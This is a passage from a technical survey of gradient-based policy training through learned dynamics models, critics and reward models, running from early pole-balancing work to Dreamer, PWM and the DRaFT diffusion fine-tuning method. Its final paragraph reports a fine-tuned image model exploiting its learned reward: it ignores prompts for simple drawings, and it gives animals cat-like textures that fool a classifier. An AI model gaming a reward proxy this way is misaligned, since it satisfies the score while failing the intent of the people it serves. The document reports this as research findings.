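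Direct reinforcement learning could also do better on such tasks. In *Comparison of reinforcement algorithms on discrete functions*, Markey and Mozer compared several algorithms, including backpropagation through a learned model, on functions with multiple discrete outputs. A_R-P, which adjusts the probabilities of sampled outputs according to reward and penalty, outperformed all the others. Discrete functions are awkward for a gradient method because the correct answers lie only at the extremes, and the slope between them helps only if it happens to lead to the right one.

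### A known outcome and an unknown action

Often the learner has a target outcome as well as a score. For example, someone programming a robot arm knows where the hand should end up but not which joint angles will put it there. Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) called this learning with a *distal teacher*, where "distal" means that the target describes a distant consequence of the action and not the action itself. Hoffmann (2005) summarizes their account in *Feed-forward networks as internal models*.

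An obvious way to turn this into supervised learning is to move the arm randomly, record the joint angles and hand position for each movement, and train a network on the inverse mapping, from hand position to joint angles. This method, *direct inverse modeling*, fails when several actions lead to the same outcome.

An arm with two links, each one meter long, can put its hand 1.41 meters straight ahead in two ways. The shoulder can turn 45° up while the elbow bends 90° down, or 45° down while the elbow bends 90° up. If both solutions appear equally often in the data, a network trained with squared error will output their average, which is 0° for both joints. The arm will be straight and the hand will be 2 meters away, 59 centimeters past the target.

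Averaging does no harm when every mixture of valid actions is also valid. For example, if two motors have to produce a combined force of 10, (2, 8) and (6, 4) both work, and so does their average, (4, 6). In his lecture notes *Learning with Distal Teachers*, Vijayakumar states that a network can learn a non-unique inverse only when the set of valid actions is convex, meaning that it contains all the averages of its members.

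A *forward model*, which is a dynamics model in the terms used so far, avoids the problem by predicting the hand position from the joint angles. Each pair of joint angles puts the hand in exactly one place, so the training data contain no contradictions. After training, the forward model's weights stay fixed. A controller network then receives the target position and outputs joint angles, from which the forward model predicts the hand position. The error between the predicted and target positions passes back through the forward model into the controller.

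Suppose the controller starts with the shoulder 30° up and the elbow 60° down, which puts the hand at 1.73 meters. The forward model's slope shows that bending the elbow further would bring the hand closer to the target, and repeated corrections lead to the 45° and 90° solution. If the controller had started with the elbow bent the other way, it would have reached the opposite solution. Either is fine, because the loss depends on the outcome, not on whether the controller matches every action in the data. If some solutions are preferable, a designer can add a penalty to the loss, for example on large actions, as Vijayakumar suggests.

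### Variance exchanged for bias

Two trials were enough to compare the score-function and pathwise gradients in the phone user's example, and the gradients agreed on average. Calculating how much they vary over all possible trials takes a little more algebra.

Suppose a policy's action is a = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward is −(a − 2)². At θ = 0, the action equals ε, the average reward is −5, and the exact gradient of that average is 4. The score-function estimate multiplies the reward by ε, which gives −ε³ + 4ε² − 4ε. Its mean is 4 because ε² averages 1 and the odd powers average 0. The pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward, −2(a − 2), which equals 4 − 2ε and also averages 4.

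| Estimator | Estimate from one sample | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function | −ε³ + 4ε² − 4ε | 4 | 87 |
| Score-function, with the mean reward as baseline | −ε³ + 4ε² + ε | 4 | 42 |
| Pathwise, true reward | 4 − 2ε | 4 | 4 |
| Pathwise, learned model with its peak at 2.5 | 5 − 2ε | 5 | 4 |

Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so it takes about 22 score-function samples, or 11 with the baseline, to match the variance of a single pathwise estimate. No constant baseline brings the variance below 38.

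The gap widens when the action has more parts. Suppose the action consists of 50 numbers, each with its own noise and its own reward of the same form, and the learner observes only the total reward. The pathwise variance for each number is still 4. The score-function variance is 924, even with the mean reward as baseline, because the estimate for each number is also affected by the random variation in the other 49 rewards.

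In practice, the slope comes from a learned model. Suppose this model has the right shape but puts the peak at 2.5, as in the bottom row of the table. The variance is still only 4, and the mistake can't be detected from the estimates. The policy will settle at θ = 2.5, where the average true reward is −1.25, compared with −1 at θ = 2.

At the start, the model's gradient is 5 instead of 4, which still has the right sign. Its average squared error is lower than that of the score-function gradient with a baseline until each update averages 38 samples. When θ is between 2 and 2.5, however, the model's gradient has the wrong sign. At θ = 2.2, for example, it is 0.6 while the true gradient is −0.4, so each update moves the policy away from the best action. More samples from the model would only make the wrong direction more certain, while more samples of the true reward would eventually correct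 the score-function estimate.

If the target is known, the learner can avoid this mistake by measuring the real error and taking only the slope from the model. Suppose the reward is low because a measured outcome y misses a target of 2, and y actually equals the action a. If a forward model predicts a − 0.5 and the learner computes the error from that prediction, training stops at the mistaken peak at 2.5. If the learner uses the measured error, 2 − y, training stops at an action of 2, where that error is zero. Vijayakumar says that either error can train the controller, but the measured one is safer when the model is inaccurate. This method isn't possible in Munro's setting, because the reward alone doesn't show which side of the target the response fell on.

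The pathwise gradient's low variance also depends on a smooth reward. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the comparison with a function that has a narrow peak. As the peak got sharper, the variance of the pathwise gradient rose, while that of the score-function gradient could fall. They note that in machine learning the function is usually learned as well, so which estimator is better can change during training.

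### Delayed rewards

A model of immediate reward is a poor guide when an action's benefits come later. If the phone user followed the slope of the next reading, she would stay out of the valley that she has to cross. One remedy is to send the gradient back through a sequence of predicted steps. Another is to replace the reward model with a critic, Q(s, a), which predicts the long-term reward of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The rest of Munro's design can stay unchanged.

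Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that this gives the exact gradient if the critic is exact. For a policy μ that outputs one definite action in each state, the gradient of the expected return is

E[∇μ(s) ∇Q(s, a)], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s)

Here ∇μ(s) is the derivative of the action with respect to the policy's weights, and ∇Q(s, a) is the derivative of the critic with respect to the action. The average is over the states the policy visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1, and later states get less weight in the average in the same way.

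The formula needs no term for how changing the policy changes which states it visits, because Q already includes the effect of an action on later states. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers had believed that such a gradient didn't exist or that it required a model of the environment. A small change in the weights affects the value of a state in two ways. It changes the current action, which contributes ∇μ(s) ∇Q(s, a), and it changes all later actions, which contributes γ times the change in the value of the next state. Splitting that change in the same way at each step leaves one copy of ∇μ(s) ∇Q(s, a) for every state visited.

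Silver and colleagues also showed that the score-function gradient approaches this gradient as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. But the variance of its estimates grows as 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the actions, so the estimates can become useless as the spread shrinks. In the worked example, reducing the spread from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 87 to about 1,656. Using the mean reward as a baseline lowers it to 32, which is still far above the pathwise variance of 0.04.

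However, a policy without randomness never tries anything new. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that such a policy must be trained on *off-policy* data, which a different policy collects. That other policy is usually a noisy version of the one being trained.

Silver and colleagues compared the two gradients on a task with a horizon of one step. Each action consisted of 10, 25 or 50 numbers, and the reward fell quadratically with distance from the best action. Neither algorithm received the true slope. The deterministic one estimated it by fitting a linear critic to the rewards of noisy actions around the current one. With 50 numbers, its shortfall from the maximum reward was several orders of magnitude smaller than the other algorithm's, and its advantage grew with the number of dimensions, as the calculation above suggests. A smooth reward with a single peak is close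 to ideal for this method. On three standard control problems with few action dimensions, the deterministic algorithm was only slightly better.

They also trained a simulated octopus arm with six segments to strike a target. The policy received 50 state variables and controlled 20 action variables. All ten training runs reached a good solution, but they tested no competing algorithm on the same arm, so the result gives little evidence of relative performance.

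The theorem assumes an exact critic, but *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) points out that in practice nobody can calculate Q analytically. Silver and colleagues warn that the slope of an approximate critic may not point toward higher reward. They therefore describe a *compatible* critic, whose slope with respect to the action is a linear function of the policy's derivatives, ∇μ(s). If the critic's parameters also minimize the squared error of that slope, the remaining errors cancel in the average that updates the policy. Because samples of the true slope are hard to obtain, they fitted the critic to observed rewards in the usual way and accepted that it would only approximately minimize the slope error. A linear critic is also useful only near the current action, since it predicts ever larger rewards for ever larger actions.

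Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, applied the method to deep networks. They call their algorithm model-free because it doesn't predict the next state, though its critic is still a learned model of future reward. Deep critics generally lack the compatible form, so their errors are no longer guaranteed to cancel. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) points out that the policy uses only the critic's slope, even though the critic is usually trained to predict values accurately. Adding 100 to every prediction would make the values badly wrong but leave the slope unchanged.

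Even an accurate gradient doesn't show how far to move. If the reward is ten times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, a step size small enough to avoid overshooting in the first direction makes slow progress in the second. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) gives this as one reason ordinary gradient updates often converge slowly.

### Why training with a critic is still reinforcement learning

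For the policy, training with a critic closely resembles supervised learning. Jaeger and Geiger show that supervised regression is a special case of this kind of training. If the reward is the negative squared distance from a known correct action, it is already differentiable, so there is no need to learn a critic. Increasing the reward is then the same as reducing the squared error.

The difference lies in how the critic gets its training targets. In Munro's task, a given stimulus and response always earned the same reward, so fitting the reward model was an ordinary supervised problem. A critic has to predict rewards that haven't arrived yet, and a common target for it is

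reward + γ Q(next state, the policy's action there)

Suppose the phone user steps into the valley and the reading is 0. The critic predicts a total of 50 from the next state under her current policy, so with γ = 0.9 the target for the step is 45. Later the policy improves and the prediction for the next state rises to 80. The target for the same step is now 72, although the recorded state, action, reading and next state haven't changed.

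The target also contains one of the critic's own predictions, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Munro could freeze his reward model once it had learned where reward peaks, but a frozen critic would keep predicting the returns of an old policy. Most algorithms therefore alternate between updating the critic for the current policy and improving the policy with the slope of the critic's predictions.

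## Gradients through a sequence of predicted steps

A dynamics model's targets, unlike a critic's, don't change every time the policy improves. Applying the model repeatedly to its own predictions gives a predicted rollout. Every step of that rollout is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute how an early action affects a late reward.

### The algorithm and its chain rule

Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, outline the basic algorithm, which runs as a loop:

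1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the recorded states, actions and rewards to a store of past data.
2. Fit the dynamics model to this data, usually by squared error on the next state. If nobody can write down the reward formula, fit a reward model as well.
3. Unroll the policy inside the model. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action there, and so on for H steps. Add up the predicted rewards.
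4. Hold the model's weights fixed and backpropagate from the sum through every predicted step into the policy's weights.
5. Change the policy's weights slightly in the direction that raises the sum. After several such updates, go back to step 1 to keep coverage up to date.

Write the model as s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The effect of action a_k on a later reward r_t is

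∂r_t/∂a_k = (∂r_t/∂s_t) (∂s_t/∂s_{t−1}) ⋯ (∂s_{k+2}/∂s_{k+1}) (∂s_{k+1}/∂a_k)

Read from right to left, the factors describe how the action changes the next state, how that state changes the one after it, and so on until the reward. A state usually consists of several numbers, so each middle factor is a *Jacobian*, a table of how much each number in the new state changes with each number in the old one. To get the policy's gradient, we multiply this product by ∂a_k/∂θ, the derivative of the action with respect to the policy's weights, and sum over all pairs of an action and a later reward.

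A change in the state also changes the policy's next action, so each full Jacobian has a second term, (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s). Ma and colleagues drop this term by blocking the gradient at the policy's input, and report that this did not affect performance in their tests.

Suppose a cart drifts away from its target at 0, so that its next position is 1.1 times its current position plus the action. It starts at 1, the policy outputs zero three times, and the only reward is minus the square of the final position. The cart ends at 1.331 and the reward is −1.77. Direct reinforcement learning would receive only this reward for all three actions. The chain rule gives the slope of the reward with respect to each action, which is −3.22 for the first, −2.93 for the second and −2.66 for the third. All three actions should therefore be negative, and the first matters most because the drift amplifies the effect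 of earlier actions.

### Pole balancing and redundant inputs

Much of the early work used a cart with a pole hinged on top. The policy pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole upright, and the only feedback is a signal when the pole falls or the cart runs out of track.

In 1989, Jordan and Jacobs described one solution in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*. Their model took in the state and the force on the cart and predicted the inverse of the time until failure, so the correct output four steps before failure was 0.25. Training used the gradient of this output to adjust the policy so that the output decreased. The model never predicted the next state, so it was a critic rather than a dynamics model that could be unrolled. Eighteen of twenty runs learned to balance the pole, but they needed thousands of failures, surprisingly many for a method meant to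 calculate the right correction directly.

Two years later, Brody explained in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* why it was so slow. The model took the state and the action as inputs, but the policy computed the action from the state, so the action input was redundant. When a model's inputs are redundant, its gradients with respect to them can be meaningless even if its predictions are perfect.

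Suppose the policy always sets a = 2s, and the true outcome is s + a. Every recorded outcome then equals 3s. All of these models fit the data without error:

| Model | Prediction when a = 2s | Slope with respect to the action |
|---|---|---|
| s + a (the truth) | 3s | 1 |
| 3s | 3s | 0 |
| 9s − 3a | 3s | −3 |

The last model would push the policy in the wrong direction. Brody found that this error could persist even as the policy changed and new actions entered the data. The model could fit each new action by shifting its curve slightly while keeping the wrong slope, so the policy kept moving the wrong way until the slope flattened and learning stopped.

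Jordan and Jacobs knew about the redundancy and tried to counter it with a higher learning rate for the action input. Adding random noise to the actions also breaks the redundancy, but a critic then has to learn to predict the average effect of all future noise, which takes a long time.

Brody fixed this by putting a dynamics model between the policy and the critic. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Because physics doesn't depend on the policy, the model can be trained beforehand on arbitrary state-action pairs. The critic then evaluates only the predicted next state, so it has no redundant input. Most successful networks learned to balance the pole within 100 to 300 failures, compared with 5,000 to 30,000 trials for the earlier design, a speedup of about 50 to 100 times. Training the dynamics model added only 200 seconds of simulated time.

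The repair made learning faster but apparently not more reliable, since three of Brody's eleven networks never found a solution. It also requires collecting data from all over the state space, which gets harder as the number of state variables grows.

*Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) applied the idea to tasks where the current observation doesn't reveal the full state. The policy and the model were both recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The model predicted every input to the policy, including the "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that represented the reward, so that gradients could pass through the environment as well as the reward.

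On a version of pole balancing that hid the velocities, balancing time rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 within a few hundred trials. But the best results came from using the simulation's exact equations instead of the learned model. Schmidhuber also described a deadlock in which the policy repeats a poor action, the model predicts its consequences perfectly, and neither network gets data on the alternatives. He already considered gradient descent through time impractical when consequences come long after the action.

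### Why long horizons break the method

The chain rule multiplies together one Jacobian for each step between an action and a reward. If each step multiplies a small disturbance by 1.1, as in the drifting cart, the derivative grows by a factor of about 13,800 over 100 steps. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, so early actions receive almost no correction.

Small errors in the model's derivatives also multiply. If the true factor is 1.1 per step and the model's is 1.12, the error is less than 2% per step, but after 100 steps the model's derivative is six times too large. Errors in the predicted states and rewards build up over the rollout as well.

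The factor depends on the policy. If the policy pushes the cart back with a = −0.3s, the next position is 0.8 times the current one, and disturbances die out. A good policy can therefore make the gradient well behaved, but training has to start with a bad policy.

In a linear system like this cart, a very large derivative would be only a minor problem, because one could shrink the update and keep its direction. But many physical systems are *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the trajectories are unrelated. The derivatives along two rollouts from almost identical starting states can then be huge and have opposite signs.

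Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found that the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps on Ant, a simulated walking robot. They used a differentiable physics simulator rather than a learned model, so model error played no part. The average loss over many random rollouts was smooth, so a useful gradient existed, but finding it by averaging the gradients of individual rollouts required an impractical amount of computation.

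When Metz and colleagues backpropagated through 400 steps, no setting they tried gave a useful policy. Limiting the size of the gradient did not help, which makes sense if its direction is close to random. Cutting the gradient off at regular intervals along the rollout worked better. With intervals that were too short, the robot lunged a short distance and stayed there. Training failed when they were too long, but a narrow range in between produced a working gait. PPO, a widely used form of direct reinforcement learning, still easily outperformed every version they trained with gradients.

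Learned models have the same problem. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) fitted a probabilistic dynamics model to a task in which the policy swings a pole upright and balances it. They shifted the policy's weights in a fixed direction and measured the variance of the pathwise gradient over 1,000 predicted rollouts. The variance was about 400,000 times larger at one end of the shift than at the other, so an accurate gradient at the high-variance end would have required about 400 million rollouts. Episodes in their learning experiments on this task lasted only three seconds, with ten actions per second.

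They then tried a version of the score-function gradient on the same model. It uses the model's one-step derivatives to find how the policy's parameters affect the probability of each predicted next state, and scales that effect by the return that followed. Because it never multiplies derivatives along the whole rollout, a few hundred rollouts were enough.

Parmas and colleagues also combined the two gradients, weighting each in proportion to the inverse of its variance. In the previous section's worked comparison, the variances were 4 for the pathwise estimate and 42 for the score-function estimate with a baseline. With independent samples, the pathwise estimate would get 91% of the weight and the combination would have a variance of 3.65, lower than either alone. Their algorithm repeats this weighting at every step of the backward pass, so it can use pathwise gradients over short stretches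 even when they explode over the full rollout.

| Task | Pathwise | Score-function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up, 1% of the standard noise variance | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Pole swing-up, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Pole swing-up, 16 times the standard noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Unicycle balancing | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The percentages are success rates over 100 experiments in which the reward allowed only one correct direction for the swing. The pathwise gradient did better with very little noise and on the unicycle, so chaos does not rule out this gradient in every case. When the reward allowed the pole to swing up from either side, all three methods did worse, and the combined gradient succeeded in only 48% of runs at the standard noise level.

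### Collisions and other sudden changes

Contact causes a different problem. A ball that barely clears a wall keeps going, while one thrown slightly lower hits it and stops. The distance travelled jumps at that threshold, and the derivatives on either side don't reflect the jump.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this with a reward of 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. If a policy's actions are spread around the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean increases the average reward at a rate of about 0.4. But the reward is flat at every sampled action, so every pathwise estimate is 0. Their variance is also 0, which makes the wrong gradient look reliable. The score-function gradient avoids this bias because it uses the rewards themselves.

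Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the bias in theory but hardly helps in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, but only about one action in 2,500 lands on it. A batch of 100 actions will miss the ramp 96% of the time, and then every estimate will again be 0. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. This matters for learned models because a network with continuous outputs will usually fit a jump as a ramp, and fitting it more accurately makes the ramp steeper.

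Weighting by inverse variance fails here because the wrong estimate has almost no measured variance. Suh and colleagues therefore limit the weight of the pathwise gradient when it disagrees too much with the score-function gradient.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found that this safeguard needs many samples and separate tuning for each task, because the score-function gradient is so noisy. They propose a simpler test that compares the variation in rewards with the variation in slopes. In the threshold example, some actions earn 0 and others earn 1, but all the slopes are 0. A smooth function couldn't produce that combination, so the algorithm uses only the score-function gradient.

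They then tested whether such jumps are the main obstacle in practice. On standard simulated robotics tasks, a method that weighted the two gradients by their variance at every time step performed strongly without checking for jumps. This suggests that on those tasks, high variance matters more than the bias Suh and colleagues identified. But the experiments used simulators with exact derivatives, so they don't show how much a learned model's errors would add to these problems.

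### Short rollouts with a critic at the end

The simplest way to control the variance is to backpropagate through fewer steps. Cutting a rollout short changes the objective, however. If the phone user's rollout ends while she is in the valley, it contains all the cost of crossing and none of the benefit. A critic at the last predicted state can supply the missing part:

predicted rewards for the first few steps + γ^H V(s_H)

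Here V is a critic that takes only the state as input, and γ is the discount factor from the previous section. The gradient passes through only H Jacobians before it reaches the critic. If each step multiplies a disturbance by 1.1, the disturbance grows by a factor of 4.6 over 16 steps, compared with 13,800 over 100 steps. However, the policy now depends on the slope of the critic.

Heess and colleagues described a range of such methods in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (2015). SVG(0) uses a critic of the state and action and no dynamics model. It is much like the deterministic method of Silver and colleagues, but with a stochastic policy. SVG(1) backpropagates from a critic through one step of a dynamics model, which is essentially Brody's arrangement. SVG(∞) backpropagates through the entire recorded trajectory.

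These methods take the states from real trajectories and only the derivatives from the model. Suppose the model predicts a position of 4.8 and the real position was 5.0. The algorithm treats the difference of 0.2 as random noise, adds it back, and evaluates the next derivative at 5.0. Prediction errors therefore don't push the rollout further from reality at each step. This extends the distal-teacher work's advice, which was to measure the outcome and take only the derivative from the model. Errors in the derivatives still multiply, and these methods can't evaluate a long course of action that nobody has tried.

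### Smoother models

Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *PWM* that a learned model used for this kind of training often shouldn't reproduce every jump and chaotic detail of the environment.

They illustrate this with a thrown ball that sticks to a wall if it hits one. The goal is to choose the angle that sends the ball farthest. They fitted two small networks to predict the distance from the angle, then ran gradient-based optimization on each network and on the true function, starting from the same angle. One network used ReLU, a standard activation function, and the other used SimNorm, which divides a layer's values into groups and rescales each group into positive numbers that add up to 1.

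| Function optimized | Model error | Shortfall from the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| True physics | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate model gave the best throw because it smoothed away a local peak where the other two runs got stuck. This is a toy problem with one starting point. Smoothness alone is also not enough, since a model that predicts the same distance for every angle is smooth but useless. The model has to smooth out the details while keeping the best solution in roughly the right place.

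Georgiev and colleagues also tested a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system. Gradients through their learned models varied less than gradients through the true dynamics. A model trained to predict 16 steps ahead kept a higher signal-to-noise ratio over long rollouts than one trained to predict 3 steps ahead.

Their full system, PWM, trains its dynamics and reward models on existing data, then trains a policy by backpropagating through short predicted rollouts that end with a critic's value estimate. On five simulated locomotion tasks with up to 152 action dimensions, it earned more reward overall than SHAC, a similar method that differentiates through the true simulator. PWM did not scale well to the 152-dimensional task.

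The PWM paper also compares its method with TD-MPC2, which learns a similar model but improves its decisions by testing many action sequences before each move. On a set of 80 tasks, PWM earned up to 27% more reward without this planning, using the same data and a slightly modified version of the same model. This is good evidence that gradients through a learned model can work at a useful scale. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator, because PWM trains a separate policy for each task, in less than ten minutes, while TD-MPC2 uses one agent for all of them.

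### Models that take the whole action sequence

Ma and colleagues change the model's inputs instead of its activation functions. An ordinary dynamics model works like a recurrent network when unrolled, since each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Its derivatives can therefore explode or vanish in the same way.

Giving the full history of states and actions to a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, doesn't solve the problem, even though each output has a direct connection to every earlier input. The earlier states in that history are themselves predictions, so a gradient can still pass from state to state through the whole rollout. Ma and colleagues prove that the policy gradient can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the transformer's own derivatives are bounded.

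Their alternative, which they call an Actions World Model, predicts each state from the starting state and the list of actions so far:

s_{t+1} = g(s_1, a_1, a_2, …, a_t)

The model never takes its predicted states as input. The policy uses them to choose actions, but the algorithm blocks the gradient at the policy's input. Every reward therefore connects to every earlier action through a single application of the network, and the policy gradient can explode only if the network's own derivatives do.

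On a double-pendulum task, policies failed when trained through ordinary dynamics models or history-based transformers, but did much better when trained through a transformer that received only actions. Ma and colleagues also report that the action-only transformer beat competitive methods on a set of realistic long-horizon tasks, and that its gradients could be more useful than the simulator's.

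A bounded gradient can still be inaccurate. If the real system is chaotic, the true derivative of a late state with respect to an early action is enormous, so a network with modest derivatives must be omitting some of that sensitivity. As with PWM, this omission may be what makes the model useful for training. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows.

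### How Dreamer changed its gradient

Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns from images. The model compresses each image into a smaller internal state and predicts how that state will change, so the policy can train on imagined rollouts without the model generating images.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019) presented the first version of Dreamer, which used the pathwise gradient on tasks with continuous actions. Dreamer unrolled the policy for 15 imagined steps, used a critic to estimate the rewards beyond them, and backpropagated through the learned dynamics.

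DreamerV2 (2020) moved to Atari games, where the actions are discrete button presses. Its internal state was also discrete, with 32 variables that each took one of 32 values. Sampling a category is not differentiable, so backpropagating through it requires an approximation. The *straight-through* estimator uses the sampled category in the forward pass but treats the output as the smoothly varying probabilities in the backward pass. This gives a low-variance gradient with some bias. DreamerV2 also tested mixing this gradient with the score-function gradient. The score-function gradient worked substantially better on Atari, and backpropagation through the dynamics worked better for continuous control, so DreamerV2 used a different estimator for each.

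The first preprint of DreamerV3, in 2023, kept this division. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 uses the score-function gradient for both kinds of action, which is consistent with Georgiev and colleagues' description of DreamerV3's training as gradient-free with respect to the model. A single estimator suits DreamerV3 because it is meant to handle very different tasks with the same settings.

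With that change, DreamerV3 still learns from imagined rollouts, but its policy no longer learns from the dynamics model's gradient. It has moved from differentiating through a model to reinforcement learning inside one, as has Dreamer 4. The change doesn't show that the pathwise gradient is worse for continuous control, since PWM's policies roughly matched DreamerV3 agents trained separately on each of 30 such tasks.

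### Optimizing a plan instead of a policy

Planning can use the same chain rule to improve a single sequence of actions, a_1 to a_N, for the current state only. Because it adjusts the actions directly, it needs no derivative with respect to the weights of a policy, which have to work in every state where the policy will be used.

Thrun, Moller and Linden, in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), used gradients through a learned model to plan the actions of a simulated robot arm that had to reach a rolling ball. A second network, trained on the results of earlier planning, proposed a starting plan. The planner predicted the outcome through a chain of four copies of the model, backpropagated the error to the actions, and adjusted them nine times. The robot carried out only the first action, then planned again from the new state. The arm took a shortcut to where the ball was going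 instead of following it.

Thrun and colleagues then changed the objective so that the arm would approach from above. The arm did so without retraining, though the planner needed twice as many adjustments. A trained policy could not have switched like this, because its weights would still have encoded the old objective.

They also ran into an early version of the problem with steep ramps. In pole balancing, the reward was binary, so the gradient vanished as the model became more accurate. They trained a second model on the same data, with a penalty on large weights to make it smoother. The planner used the accurate model to predict outcomes and the smooth one to compute gradients. With four steps of look-ahead, it balanced the pole for more than 20,000 steps from most starting positions.

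LeCun prefers planning to training a policy by reinforcement learning. In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, using gradients when the actions are continuous. A policy can later learn to imitate the actions found this way, so that familiar situations no longer need a search.

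Planning takes computation at every decision, and more of it with a larger model, whereas a trained policy needs only one pass through a network. Gradient-based planning can also get stuck at a local optimum, and its derivatives still grow or shrink with the length of the plan. Many current planners therefore use the model only to score candidate plans. TD-MPC2 does this, as does the driving system in *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025). *Dream to Drive* trains its policy with gradients from a differentiable driving simulator, but when the car has to act, the system predicts a few possible trajectories, scores them and combines the actions from the best ones.

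## Gradients from reward models for images and text

Gradients from a reward model have worked best in image generation, where every stage between the policy's weights and the predicted reward is differentiable. A *diffusion model* starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps, following a text prompt. The state is the partly denoised image, and the action is the network's estimate of the noise in it. A fixed formula computes the next image from the two, so only the reward has to be learned. A preference model trained on people's choices between images can predict it.

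### DRaFT, step by step

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, sent the gradient of such a prediction back through the whole denoising process. Their method, DRaFT, repeats this loop:

1. Choose a prompt and draw an image of pure noise.
2. At each step, let the network estimate the noise ε in the current image x_t. Calculate the clean image that this estimate implies, x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε) / α_t. Then put a smaller amount of the noise back, x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε. The fixed numbers α and σ set the proportions of image and noise.
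3. Score the finished image with the reward model.
4. Backpropagate from the score through the reward model and all the denoising steps into the network's weights.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The only random ingredient is the starting noise, which doesn't depend on the weights, so this is a pathwise gradient.

Backpropagation through 50 passes of a large network takes a lot of memory. Clark and colleagues store only the input to each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass. They also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones (LoRA). This also lets them produce a model partway between the original and the fine-tuned one by multiplying the added weights by a number between 0 and 1.

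### Why a shorter gradient works better

The model generates an image in 50 steps, which is enough for the gradient to explode, as it does in long rollouts of a dynamics model. DRaFT-K therefore backpropagates through only the last K of the 50 steps.

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, to maximize HPSv2, a preference model. After 10,000 training steps, the average scores on new prompts were:

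| Version | Denoising steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, with extra noise samples | 0.3536 |

The full gradient gave the smallest improvement. Limiting its size helped considerably but didn't eliminate the difference. When K was above 30, the gradient was almost at right angles to the one-step gradient, so the two would change the weights in nearly unrelated ways.

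Correcting only the last step can improve a whole image, even though the composition is settled much earlier, because the same weights do the denoising at every step. A correction learned at the end therefore also changes the early steps. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching on the fine-tuned weights for only the last few steps. The images hardly changed until the new weights had been active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

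DRaFT-LV (low variance) computes extra gradients from each generated image. It adds a little fresh noise to the image, removes the noise with a single denoising step, scores the result and backpropagates. It does this twice per image and adds the gradients to the original one. Each repetition needs one pass through the denoising network instead of 50, so the extra computation is only about 10%, and training is about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1.

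Clark and colleagues also tried the deterministic policy gradient of Silver and colleagues, using a critic adapted from the reward model. This method outperformed DRaFT-50 but not the truncated versions of DRaFT. One difficulty was that the critic predicted the final reward poorly from very noisy images.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

DDPO, the reinforcement learning method in the comparison, treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The task was to raise the scores that an aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10, gave to images generated from the names of 45 common animals. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 queries to the predictor. According to Clark and colleagues, DRaFT maximized the score more than 200 times faster. They got the DDPO results from its developers because the published results came from code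 with a bug.

This is strong evidence that gradients save computation when they are available. It is weaker evidence about image quality, because both methods optimized the same learned score. Evaluating with a different preference model is a more demanding test. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore, its HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875. The new score was higher than that of every untuned model in their table, including newer and larger ones, but the gain was only 23% of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. This test still isn't fully independent, since both preference models are fine-tuned versions of the same network.

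After a longer training run on a combination of rewards, the model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. But it also produced elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In another experiment, the reward was high when a standard image classifier mistook the requested animal for a cat. The fine-tuned model kept the animal's shape but gave it cat-like textures, which were enough to make the classifier misidentify it.

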